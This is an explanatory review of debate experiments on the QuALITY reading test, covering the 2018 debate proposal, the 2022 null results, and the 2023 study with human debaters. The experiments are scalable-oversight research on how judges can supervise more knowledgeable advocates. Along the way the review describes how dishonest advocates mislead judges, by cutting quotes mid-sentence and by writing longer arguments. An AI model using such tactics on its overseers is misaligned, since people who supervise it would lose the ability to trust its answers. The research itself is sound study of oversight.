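# Debate experiments on the QuALITY reading test: the 2022 null results and the later positive ones

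## Debate, the QuALITY questions and how a judge's gain is measured

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, who knows less than they do, decides between them. People or language models can fill any of the three roles. Researchers study debate as a way to get correct answers from AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Many of the experiments have used the same set of reading-comprehension questions, QuALITY, but their results conflict.

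### The problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) wrote in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, that human feedback has to stay accurate even when AI systems reach and then pass the level of human experts. Researchers call the search for ways to keep it accurate "scalable oversight". Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that, without such a method, raters who cannot tell true from false will train models merely to sound truthful.

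In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to judge. A person can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Other tasks are harder still to supervise because the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might itself be wrong in a way the person misses, and so might the criticism of that criticism. In a debate, two systems trade points until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle.

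In a debate, two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. A human then reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each agent only for winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches or the season. The exchange follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are good enough, its outcome is evidence about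 the whole tree.

The proposal also includes a mathematical analogy that gives a reason to expect the number of turns to matter. It replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for "convinced" and 0 for "not convinced". A single agent answering question q can succeed if there is some answer x with H(q, x) = 1. Problems of this kind form the class NP. With an opponent, the agent can succeed only if there is some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the same fast judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never misapplies the rules.

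With real people and real systems, the debate proposal rests on one assumption, which "AI Safety via Debate" calls its central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies can expect to be exposed, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. The paper treats whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and notes that it could fail if judges cling to what they already believe or can't follow the argument.

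### Hidden information in place of a smarter debater

In 2018 no system could out-argue people in ordinary language, so experiments needed another way to give debaters an advantage over the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can pass on.

They tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a digit. One committed to the correct label and the other to a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the correct label won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, and this restriction is essential because a debate is not useful if the judge never sees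 real evidence.

The QuALITY experiments have the same structure, with a story in place of the image and verbatim quotes in place of pixels. An experiment has an information gap when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and a capability gap when they have no private text but are more able than the judge. An information gap is much easier to arrange, but it imitates only one of the ways a future system might surpass its supervisors.

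The 2018 rules of Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, and the two could even agree. The QuALITY studies mostly assign the answers instead, so that one debater defends the right answer and the other defends a wrong one. The experimenters then know in each case whether the judge picked the right answer.

### The QuALITY questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built the *QuALITY* question set at New York University to test whether language models could understand long texts. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions with four options each, on texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). Three quarters of the questions are about stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The question writers, many of whom had a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and earned a bonus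 for questions that proved difficult. Many questions call for interpretation, such as how a character feels about the rest of the crew, so readers can't answer them just by looking up a phrase.

Two groups of readers then tested each question. Five people read the question and the options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer after the text disappeared. Another three to five people read the whole text with no time limit, answered, and marked any question they found ambiguous. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that most untimed readers called ambiguous or that had no majority answer. The hard subset is the 3,360 remaining questions that most of the timed readers got wrong, almost exactly half the total. To check that these were still answerable, Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to three new readers with unlimited time,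 whose majority answer was correct on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

"Hard" therefore means hard to answer quickly, not necessarily that the answer is scattered over the whole story. When untimed readers rated how much context the hard questions needed, only about a quarter of their ratings were for a third of the text or more, and nearly a fifth were for just a sentence or two. Michael and colleagues left out questions of that last kind because a single well-chosen quote might settle them.

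Fiction suits the test because the judge cannot know the answer beforehand, whereas a judge of a debate about the causes of a real war would bring opinions and half-remembered facts. Michael and colleagues asked their judges before each debate how likely each answer was to be correct, and in 91% of debates the judge put the probability between 45% and 55%.

The protection is weaker when the judge is a language model, since Project Gutenberg's stories are public and probably in its training data. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore tested their judge models with no story and no debate. The wording of the options can also hint at the answer. The best program that Pang and colleagues tested on the questions and options alone scored 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

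A debate has two sides, so the experimenters keep the correct answer and one wrong one, the distractor, and discard the other two. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, accepted a wrong option if at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues started from the hard subset and used the option that untimed readers most often named the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues drew a wrong option at random, which probably makes the choice easier. In every case, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The questions are also easier than the "hard" label suggests, because the label was assigned when readers had four options.

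### Accuracy and calibration

The main measure in all these studies is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer.

Several of the debate experiments also measure calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters for supervision because a supervisor who knows when to doubt a verdict can set it aside.

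Michael and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted judgements by stated confidence into bands ten percentage points wide, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more judgements. Khan and colleagues used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the judge gave an answer and o is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better on both measures. Under the Brier score, a judge who gives 95% to a wrong answer scores 0.90 on that judgement, while one who gives 50% scores 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a judge who always says 50% and is right half the time has an expected calibration error of zero.

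### Baselines

The claim that debate helps is always a comparison with some baseline, so an accuracy figure for debate means little alone. The QuALITY studies have used four baselines.

A judge with no help sees only the question and the two answers. People in this position answered 60% of questions correctly in Khan and colleagues' experiments, above the 50% expected from guessing, so this baseline needs to be measured too.

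With limited reading, the judge can open the story itself for a short time. Parrish and colleagues allowed 90 seconds in their single-turn study.

A third baseline gives judges the debaters' quotes without their arguments, to separate the value of the evidence from the value of the arguments. Parrish and colleagues used it in the single-turn study, and it is the only baseline in their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). In both studies, judges in this baseline could also open the story, for up to five minutes in the follow-up.

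The fourth is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has read the story and who, half the time, must defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst case of present-day training, in which one system tries to please a rater who cannot check it. Khan and colleagues ran it once with the adviser defending each answer and averaged the two accuracies. Kenton and colleagues cautioned that it is probably an easy baseline to beat because the adviser defends the wrong answer so often.

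An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In a story, Captain Orrin turns the ship around one day short of port. Judges must decide whether Orrin learned that the cargo was stolen (the right answer) or feared a mutiny (the distractor). Suppose 75 of 100 judges answer correctly after a debate, and a separate group of 100 answers under each baseline.

| What the comparison group has | Correct answers (invented) | What 75 after a debate amounts to |
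|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 50 | a gain of 25 |
| A few minutes with the story | 75 | no gain |
| Quotes without arguments, plus the story | 78 | a loss of 3 |
| Consultancy | 65 | a gain of 10 |

The consultancy figure averages two cases. Perhaps 90 judges in 100 answer correctly when the adviser defends the right answer, and only 40 when the adviser defends the wrong one, the mutiny.

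Khan and colleagues also compared the gain from debate with the most a judge could hope to gain, based on the accuracy of judges who have the full text. Their "performance gap recovered" is (debate accuracy − no-help accuracy) / (full-text accuracy − no-help accuracy). If 95 of 100 judges with the full text answered the question about Captain Orrin correctly, compared with 75 with debate and 50 with no help, debate would have recovered (75 − 50) / (95 − 50), or about 56% of the gap.

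The example holds the debate fixed while the baseline changes, but in the real studies the two change together. When Parrish and colleagues let the comparison group open the story, the judges with arguments could open it too. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates saw only quotes from the story. For this reason, Michael and colleagues warned that their accuracy figures are not comparable with those of 2022.

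In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found, first with one turn of argument and then with two, that debaters' arguments did not make people more accurate on QuALITY questions. But two later studies that drew on the same question set found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues (2023) used skilled human debaters, and Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models.

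## The single-turn study of April 2022

Parrish and colleagues wanted to know whether people could answer hard questions about a story without taking the time to read it. Bowman, a co-author, explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022) that reading time stood in for expertise. The writers, who spent about 20 minutes reading the whole text, were the experts, and the judges, who had 90 seconds with it, were the non-experts. The group hired people to write the arguments because the language models of early 2022 performed poorly on long texts, and skilled human writers would better show whether the approach could work at all.

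### One argument for each answer

Fourteen experienced writers, hired through a freelancing site, read the stories in full. For each question, a writer argued for one assigned option in at most 500 characters and supported the argument with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each. Writers did not see the argument for the other option, so they could not respond to it.

Each time a judge picked the option a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if that option was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The experimenters did not reveal which option was correct until the judges' results came back. As in the 2018 proposal, the reward was for persuading the judge, whether or not the writer's option was correct. Parrish and colleagues released a dataset of 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions, with an average of 2.4 quotes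 per argument.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a short reading test. A judge first read the question and the two options with no time limit, then started a 90-second timer, which revealed the whole story and whatever help the condition allowed. When the timer ran out everything disappeared, and the judge had another 30 seconds to settle on an answer. There were three conditions:

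- **Story only.** The judge could skim or search the text.
- **Story and quotes.** The judge also saw the quotes that the writers had picked for each option. Clicking on a quote scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it.
- **Story, quotes and arguments.** The judge saw all of this plus the two written arguments.

Three people judged each question in each condition. The same judges rotated through all three conditions, but no one judged the same question twice.

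### An example: the retired space pilot

One example in Parrish and colleagues' paper comes from Mack Reynolds's *Spaceman on a Spree* (1963). Si Pond, the only trained space pilot left, retires at thirty. His superiors, who want him to keep flying, give him a banquet and a gold watch. Si goes to celebrate at the Kudos Room, a Manhattan hotel bar where celebrities are supposed to gather. A woman there snubs him until she notices the space pin on his lapel and recognises him from the broadcast of the banquet.

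The question is what clearly showed Si's humility. The correct option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, and the distractor is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

The writer defending the correct option argued that Si idealises the Kudos Room, seems taken aback when the woman recognises him, and is as dazzled by her as she is by him. In the three quotes, Si enjoys the kind of drink he had dreamed about in space, he gives a flustered reply when she asks about the pin, and she is excited to meet him.

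The writer defending the distractor argued that Si has no interest in symbols of prestige and wants only enough money to live on. Two quotes show that he chose to retire on a limited income instead of flying a few more trips for a better one. The third shows that he would have liked a more tangible reward than a watch.

Both sides look plausible, and both have weaknesses that the judge would have to find alone. The first quote for the correct option stops in the middle of a sentence, as Si sips his drink. In the story, he then looks round at the other guests and is disappointed to see no celebrities he recognises. That is probably the best evidence that he doesn't think of himself as one, and the writer left it out. The quote about the watch also stops in mid-sentence, just before the story explains that the more tangible reward Si wanted was some shares for his portfolio. Wanting shares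 instead of a watch doesn't suggest humility. Si also cares about prestige, and makes sure to put on his space pin before going out because he thinks a bit of it will help.

In a debate with replies, an opponent could have pointed out any of this. Here, a judge could find the missing words by clicking on a quote, but this used up some of the 90 seconds. The two arguments and six quotes total about 360 words, which take the full 90 seconds to read at an ordinary pace of around 240 words a minute, leaving no time for the story.

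### Quotes helped and arguments did not

Judges were most accurate with the story and quotes, slightly less accurate when they also had the arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. The order was the same whether Parrish and colleagues counted questions that all three judges got right or that at least two did. Their main chart shows these results without exact figures, but an appendix breaks down judge accuracy by whether the distractor qualified through the timed readers, the untimed readers or both. About half of the questions met both criteria.

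| How the distractor qualified | Story only | Story and quotes | Story, quotes and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

On the questions that met both criteria, quotes raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 1.6. The other two rows show the same pattern. Untimed readers in Pang and colleagues' tests did far better than the judges, even with four options to choose from, so the judges had plenty of room to improve.

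Parrish and colleagues did not report a significance test for the gaps between conditions, but a rough calculation gives some idea of how far to trust them. If half of the 1,472 questions belong in the first row, three judges per question make about 2,200 judgements in each condition. The standard error of the difference between two conditions, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is then about 1.3 points. It could be larger, because each judge answered many questions, so the judgements are not fully independent. The gain from quotes is about four times the standard error and is unlikely to be luck. The loss from arguments in that row could easily be luck, although all three rows show a loss, which hints at slight harm. If the arguments had added five points, a study of this size would probably have detected it.

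### Time limits and the pull of longer arguments

Giving judges more time to use the arguments hardly changed their accuracy. Parrish and colleagues had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a separate group of judges while the writers were still at work. They first raised the limit because several judges said they did not have time to read the arguments. People tended to do slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90, and any gain from extra time appeared mainly in the story-only condition.

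This check is weaker than it looks, because no round compared 60 seconds with 120 directly. The first round used only the 60-second limit, the second split the questions between 60 and 90 seconds, and the third split them between 90 and 120. By the third round, the judges also had more practice and the writers had seen feedback on their earlier arguments. All three limits are very short compared with the 20 minutes needed to read a story. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that even 120 seconds might be too short, though they would then have expected the effect of extra time to vary more between judges.

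In the main experiment, most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up. The median time was 69 seconds with the story only, 54 with quotes, and 57 with quotes and arguments. Quotes made judges faster and more accurate, perhaps because judges had less searching to do.

The arguments, however, added only three seconds to the median time. The two arguments about Si total about 165 words, or some 40 seconds of reading at an ordinary pace, so judges must have skimmed them, skipped them, or read them at the expense of the quotes and the story. Judges had a reason to hurry, since they earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 for a correct answer, however long they took. Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate, but that comparison is between different people, so it can't show what the same person would have done with more time and a reason to use it.

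A survey of 91 of the judges is consistent with this. Judges who said they read the quotes were significantly more accurate in both conditions that included quotes. Accuracy did not differ significantly between judges who said they read the arguments and those who said they ignored them. About a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments.

The arguments still influenced some decisions. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the option it defended than when they had the story alone. Each extra quote raised the rate by 4.2 points when judges also had the arguments and by 2.8 points when they had only the quotes. These effects are small but statistically significant. They are also a bad sign for a method that depends on judges weighing what debaters write. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones,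 so a judge who favours the longer argument is responding to something unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

### What the comparison leaves out

The main comparison measures how much the arguments help a judge who already has the quotes. But the writers also chose the quotes, and they did so to persuade the judge of opposite answers. In the 2018 digit experiment, the debaters only chose which pixels to reveal. If choosing evidence counts as part of debate, the fair comparison is between the story alone and the story with both quotes and arguments. Judges with quotes and arguments beat judges with the story alone in every row of the table, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. The conclusion in the study's title, that single-turn debate does not help, therefore depends on treating the quotes as part of the baseline. Quotes kept a special status in later work. In 2024, Khan and colleagues told their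 judges to trust only quotes that a program had matched to the text.

Judges could open the story in every condition, so they never had to depend on the writers. With the story alone they got about two thirds of the questions right, so the arguments had to improve on what a quick search could turn up. This is a reasonable test of whether arguments help a hurried reader, but a poor test of debate as a way to supervise systems whose evidence the judge cannot check. The study also did not measure how accurate judges would be with only the arguments and quotes.

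The judges also gave their answers without saying how confident they were, so the results can't show whether the arguments improved their calibration.

### How the authors read the result

Parrish and colleagues concluded much less than their title suggests. They wrote that the negative result might be specific to their setup and was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. Bowman called the result a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice.

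Their main explanation was that the two arguments were independent. The strength of debate may come from replies that point out specific flaws in the other side's argument, which would take several rounds. Bowman added that a single round relies on an extremely careful judge, which people working against the clock were not. Several rounds would probably be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence the debate. The example of Si makes this plausible, since someone with the story in hand could easily point out gaps in both arguments that a judge could easily miss in 90 seconds.

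Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments at OpenAI, raised a different difficulty in a reply to Bowman's post. In her own trials with a short story, debaters often could not explain why they thought a passage did or did not imply something. Their reading rested on style, word choice and general expectations, which are hard to set out as an argument. Evidence could also be spread over many quotes, each of them weak. More rounds would not obviously solve either problem, and both seem likely to arise with a question about a character's humility. Barnes still guessed that lack of depth was the limiting factor in this study's debates.

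Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, also replied. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, though the debates might have to become quite complicated. He wrote that if they could not, it would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or about the nature of human reasoning. Bowman's group had already chosen debates with rebuttals as its next step.

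## The two-turn study of October 2022

Six months later, Parrish and colleagues tested whether rebuttals would make the arguments more useful. They took questions, arguments and quotes from the single-turn dataset and added a written counter-argument to each argument. Bowman described the study as a quick way to find out whether longer debates on this task were worth trying.

### A rebuttal for each argument

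A new group of freelance writers produced the counter-arguments. Each writer could read the whole story and saw both original arguments, then attacked one of them. Writers were told to respond to that argument rather than just make a separate case for the other answer. When Parrish and colleagues checked a sample, 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the original argument. They rated the writing above 7 out of 10 on average. Nobody replied to the counter-arguments, and judges could not ask questions.

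Writers who argued for the right answer earned $0.20 for each judge who chose it, while those who argued for the wrong answer earned $0.75 for each judge who chose it or abstained.

In one of the stories, an alien ship run by a machine is carrying Kane and several other people off to its masters. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its master, and the distractor is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

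The original argument for the distractor is that the machine's masters are probably bounty hunters, because they want the captives undamaged. The counter-argument against the distractor is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. It includes a new quote, in which the machine explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The counter-argument for the distractor is that the masters set a trap, supported by a quote about rabbits in a snare. It repeats the claim that they are bounty hunters, based on "context clues".

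The quote about questioning and examining the passengers nearly settles the question, and a writer brought it up because they had to write a rebuttal. But judges in the comparison condition also saw the quotes. If rebuttals help mainly by bringing out better quotes, that benefit would be counted in this design as an effect of the quotes rather than of the debate.

### Two judgements per question

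Parrish and colleagues selected freelance judges for their accuracy in a pilot. The judges judged each question twice. The first time, they had up to five minutes with the story, the original quotes and, in one condition, the original arguments. The second time, they had up to five more minutes and also saw the new quotes, with or without the counter-arguments. The study had no story-only condition because the April study had already found that quotes help.

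The time limit was based on the pilot, which at first hid the story from judges. Three quarters of the selected judges had needed no more than 101 seconds for the original arguments and quotes, then no more than 195 seconds once they could open the story, which adds up to just under five minutes. April's 90-second limit had barely been long enough to read the arguments, so the new limit removes lack of time, one of the simplest explanations for the April result.

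### Paying judges to admit doubt

Judges answered on a slider with seven positions. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three positions on either side meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in that answer. Parrish and colleagues used two payment schemes, a simple one and then a stricter one. The bonuses, in cents, were:

| Slider position | Simple scheme | Stricter scheme |
|---|---|---|
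| Right, completely confident | +60 | +45 |
| Right, moderately confident | +45 | +40 |
| Right, slightly confident | +30 | +35 |
| Abstain | +15 | +20 |
| Wrong, slightly confident | −5 | −17 |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −30 | −33 |
| Wrong, completely confident | −60 | −55 |

Under the simple scheme, a judge with a 70% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 5 = 19.5 cents for a slightly confident answer and 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 60 = 24 cents for a completely confident one, compared with 15 cents for abstaining. Under the stricter scheme, the same judge would average 0.7 × 35 − 0.3 × 17 = 19.4 cents for a slightly confident answer and 15 cents for a completely confident one, both less than the 20 cents for abstaining.

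Parrish and colleagues said the simple scheme favoured abstaining below 60% confidence and the stricter one below 75%. They had compared strategies in steps of five percentage points. The exact break-even points are about 57% and 71%.

The simple scheme gave judges little reason to abstain. Even when both answers were equally likely to be right, abstaining earned only 2.5 cents more than a slightly confident guess. In a survey after the pilot, several judges also said that they disliked seeming indecisive, or thought that their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. Judges were more confident than expected in the first two rounds of the main task, so the experimenters switched to the stricter scheme. They also told judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly and would not get them removed from the study. Because the two schemes ran one after the other, judges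 had more practice by the time they used the second.

### No gain from arguments or rebuttals

Parrish and colleagues reported how often judges were right, were wrong or abstained. The last column below gives the judges' accuracy excluding abstentions. In the first row, for example, it is 74.8 / (74.8 + 17.1), or 81.4%.

| Scheme and judgement | Help besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions |
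|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | Quotes | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Simple, first | Quotes and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Simple, second | Quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Simple, second | Quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Stricter, first | Quotes | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Stricter, first | Quotes and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
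| Stricter, second | Quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Stricter, second | Quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were about three points less accurate than judges without them. Under the stricter scheme, there was practically no difference.

The study mainly tested the rebuttals, which had almost no effect on accuracy. Under the simple scheme, accuracy fell by 0.4 points between the first and second judgements, both with and without the rebuttals. Under the stricter scheme, it rose by slightly less than one point in both conditions.

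The abstentions may explain why the three-point gap disappeared. Under the stricter scheme, the share of right answers in the first judgements of judges without arguments fell by 11.5 points, and the share of wrong answers fell by 3.4 points. If the questions were equally hard in both periods, about 77% of the answers these judges now withheld would have been right, compared with about 63% for judges with arguments. Some judges seem to have been following arguments when they had little basis for a decision, and to have stopped once the scheme no longer rewarded this. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares different rounds of the study.

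### What thirteen judges can show

Parrish and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether such differences could be due to chance. It compares the average effect of a condition with how much that effect varies from judge to judge. The three factors were whether judges saw arguments, whether the judgement was the first or second, and whether the payment scheme was simple or stricter. None had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination, when abstentions were left out.

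A second analysis used all seven slider positions and found one significant effect, F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01. This effect came from the payment scheme rather than the arguments, as judges changed how they used the slider when the bonuses changed.

The 12 is the number of judges in the analysis minus one, according to a formula in the statistics lesson *ANOVA with One Within-subject Variable (3 of 4)* for experiments in which the same people take part in both of two conditions. The analysis therefore covered 13 judges, three fewer than the 16 selected after the pilot.

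Thirteen judges is a small group for detecting a modest effect. In *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, Brysbaert (2019) considered an effect that averages 0.4 times its standard deviation across people, a typical size in psychology. An experiment with 10 people would detect it 24% of the time and one with 30 people 49% of the time, while an 80% chance requires 52 people. With 13 judges, the chance is less than a third. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) documented that small experiments of this kind are common in research on language processing.

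Parrish and colleagues did not report how many questions each judge answered, so estimating in percentage points how large a gain the study could detect requires assumptions. Suppose that under each scheme every judge answered 100 questions with arguments and 100 without, and that arguments had the same true effect on everyone. With accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the average difference would be about 1.6 points. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain, the gain would have to be nearly five points. If arguments helped some judges and misled others, the average gain would have to be larger.

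The arguments also had little room to improve judges' accuracy. Judges with only the story and quotes were right about 81% of the time when they answered. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the majority answer of three untimed readers was right on 93.5% of questions, with four options to choose from. Closing a quarter of that gap would have added about three percentage points, a gain the study would probably have missed.

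The results count against a large benefit. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about seven points to roughly zero under the simple scheme, and from a loss of about four points to a gain of about four under the stricter one. But a non-significant result is not evidence that an effect is absent, and Brysbaert calculated that a design like this one would need about 215 people to show that an effect is negligible.

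### The abstract and the conclusion

In the abstract, Parrish and colleagues generalise from these results, suggesting that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension as a whole. They are more careful in the conclusion, where they write that the advantages of debate "may not translate to reading comprehension tasks" and that debate might still help elsewhere, for example with highly technical questions.

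The data do not fully support the conclusion's claim that debate may harm accuracy, especially when judges have little reason to abstain. The evidence for this is the three-point loss under the simple scheme, which was not statistically significant.

Bowman's summary was narrower than either. He wrote that the group was "still broadly optimistic about debate", though not on this task and not in a setting that limited both time and discussion. His summary fits the evidence better, because the study tested a single written rebuttal while the judge had the story open.

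### Factual and interpretive questions

While rating arguments from four of the stories, Parrish and colleagues noticed that the questions fell into two broad classes.

In the first class, one answer is clearly right and the other is false. Writers defending the right answer built their case on facts and key quotes. Their opponents had to take facts out of context or lie, which put them at a strong disadvantage. The question about the alien ship seems to belong here, since a judge can search the story for bounty hunters and find none.

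Questions in the second class ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers may be defensible, with one better or more complete. The arguments for the two sides were more evenly matched, and several raters thought that these questions were open to real debate. The April study's question about Si Pond's humility is probably of this kind. Parrish and colleagues suspected that such questions make debate on multiple-choice reading tests especially difficult.

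The explanation is plausible because debate is supposed to work by exposing false claims. If the weaker answer is only a less complete reading of the story, its defender may not have to say anything false, which leaves the opponent nothing false to refute. Barnes also had trouble with debates about what a passage implies, which fits this explanation.

Pang and colleagues classified a sample of 500 QuALITY questions and found that 28% called for interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. If arguments added five points on the other questions and nothing on these, the overall gain would be about 3.6 points, which a study with 13 judges could easily miss.

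However, Parrish and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the two classes, so their suspicion remains untested. The questions may also be less arguable than they seemed to the raters. In Pang and colleagues' tests, individual readers who had read the whole text judged hard questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time. A question with a clear best answer for someone who has read the story may still look evenly balanced to someone who has seen only a few quotes and two opposing arguments.

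Later evidence suggests that debate can work even when questions are open to interpretation. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable on about 10% of questions. But only 4% of the debates that judges got wrong, probably one of about two dozen, involved an answer that readers had to infer well beyond the text. The study used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, though, which probably excluded many of the most arguable ones.

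## The 2023 study with competitive debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues departed from the 2022 studies by never showing judges the story and by not fixing the length of debates. They suspected that these changes, together with letting the judge ask questions, explained why their result differed from the earlier ones.

The researchers collected their data between February and August 2023, after pilots in autumn 2022. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Two or three of them usually read each story to debate it, and the others judged. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because the quotes from one debate could have given away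 the answer in another.

### How a debate ran

The judge first read the question and the two answers and gave each answer a probability. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that the judge, the first debater and the second debater took turns until the judge ended the debate.

A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The judge's screen highlighted the quotes in yellow to show that they were verbatim, and a side panel listed them in the order they appear in the story. On each turn, the judge could ask questions, demand evidence or explain a doubt, and then gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see. The two debaters' speeches always appeared together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay might otherwise have given them away.

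Several of these rules came from the pilots. Simultaneous openings make the debater with the wrong answer commit to an account of the story before seeing the honest debater's. The judge got a speaking role because debaters facing a silent judge could not tell whether a rebuttal had worked, so they kept repeating the same points. In those debates, honest debaters also often stopped too early because they overrated their own case.

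Irving and colleagues had wanted judges to rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because an honest debater can misread a story. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Judges still usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the debater with the right answer lied, thinking it would help.

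### The judge's score

When a debate ended, the judge received a score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are never above zero. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1.

Suppose a judge reads the opening statements, asks for one more round, and stops after the second round with 90% on one answer. If that answer is right, the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.05, or about −0.20. If it is wrong, the right answer got 10%, and the score is log₂(0.1) − 0.05, or about −3.37. A well-calibrated judge is right nine times out of ten at this level of confidence, so the average score is 0.9 × (−0.20) + 0.1 × (−3.37), or about −0.52.

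A third round would lower this judge's score by another 0.05. If it raised the judge's confidence to 92%, the average score before the penalty would rise from −0.47 to −0.40, which is more than the penalty takes away. A rise to only 91% would not make up for the penalty. Michael and colleagues chose the size of the penalty with this sort of calculation in mind.

Because the scoring is logarithmic, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Before the penalty, a judge who is 70% sure averages −0.88 by reporting 70% and −1.10 by reporting 90%.

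The penalty for continuing a debate preserves the information gap between the debaters and the judge. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters quoting as much as they could would reveal 1.8% of a typical story per round. Without the penalty, a debate could run long enough for the judge to read the whole story.

Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. The score included no penalty for longer debates, because a penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. Scores only determined leaderboard places, and judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores.

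### Consultancy as a worst case

The comparison group judged consultancies. The adviser, or consultant, could write 1,500 characters per turn, including 500 characters of quotes, so a round could contain as much argument and evidence as a round of debate. The judge again asked questions and decided when to stop.

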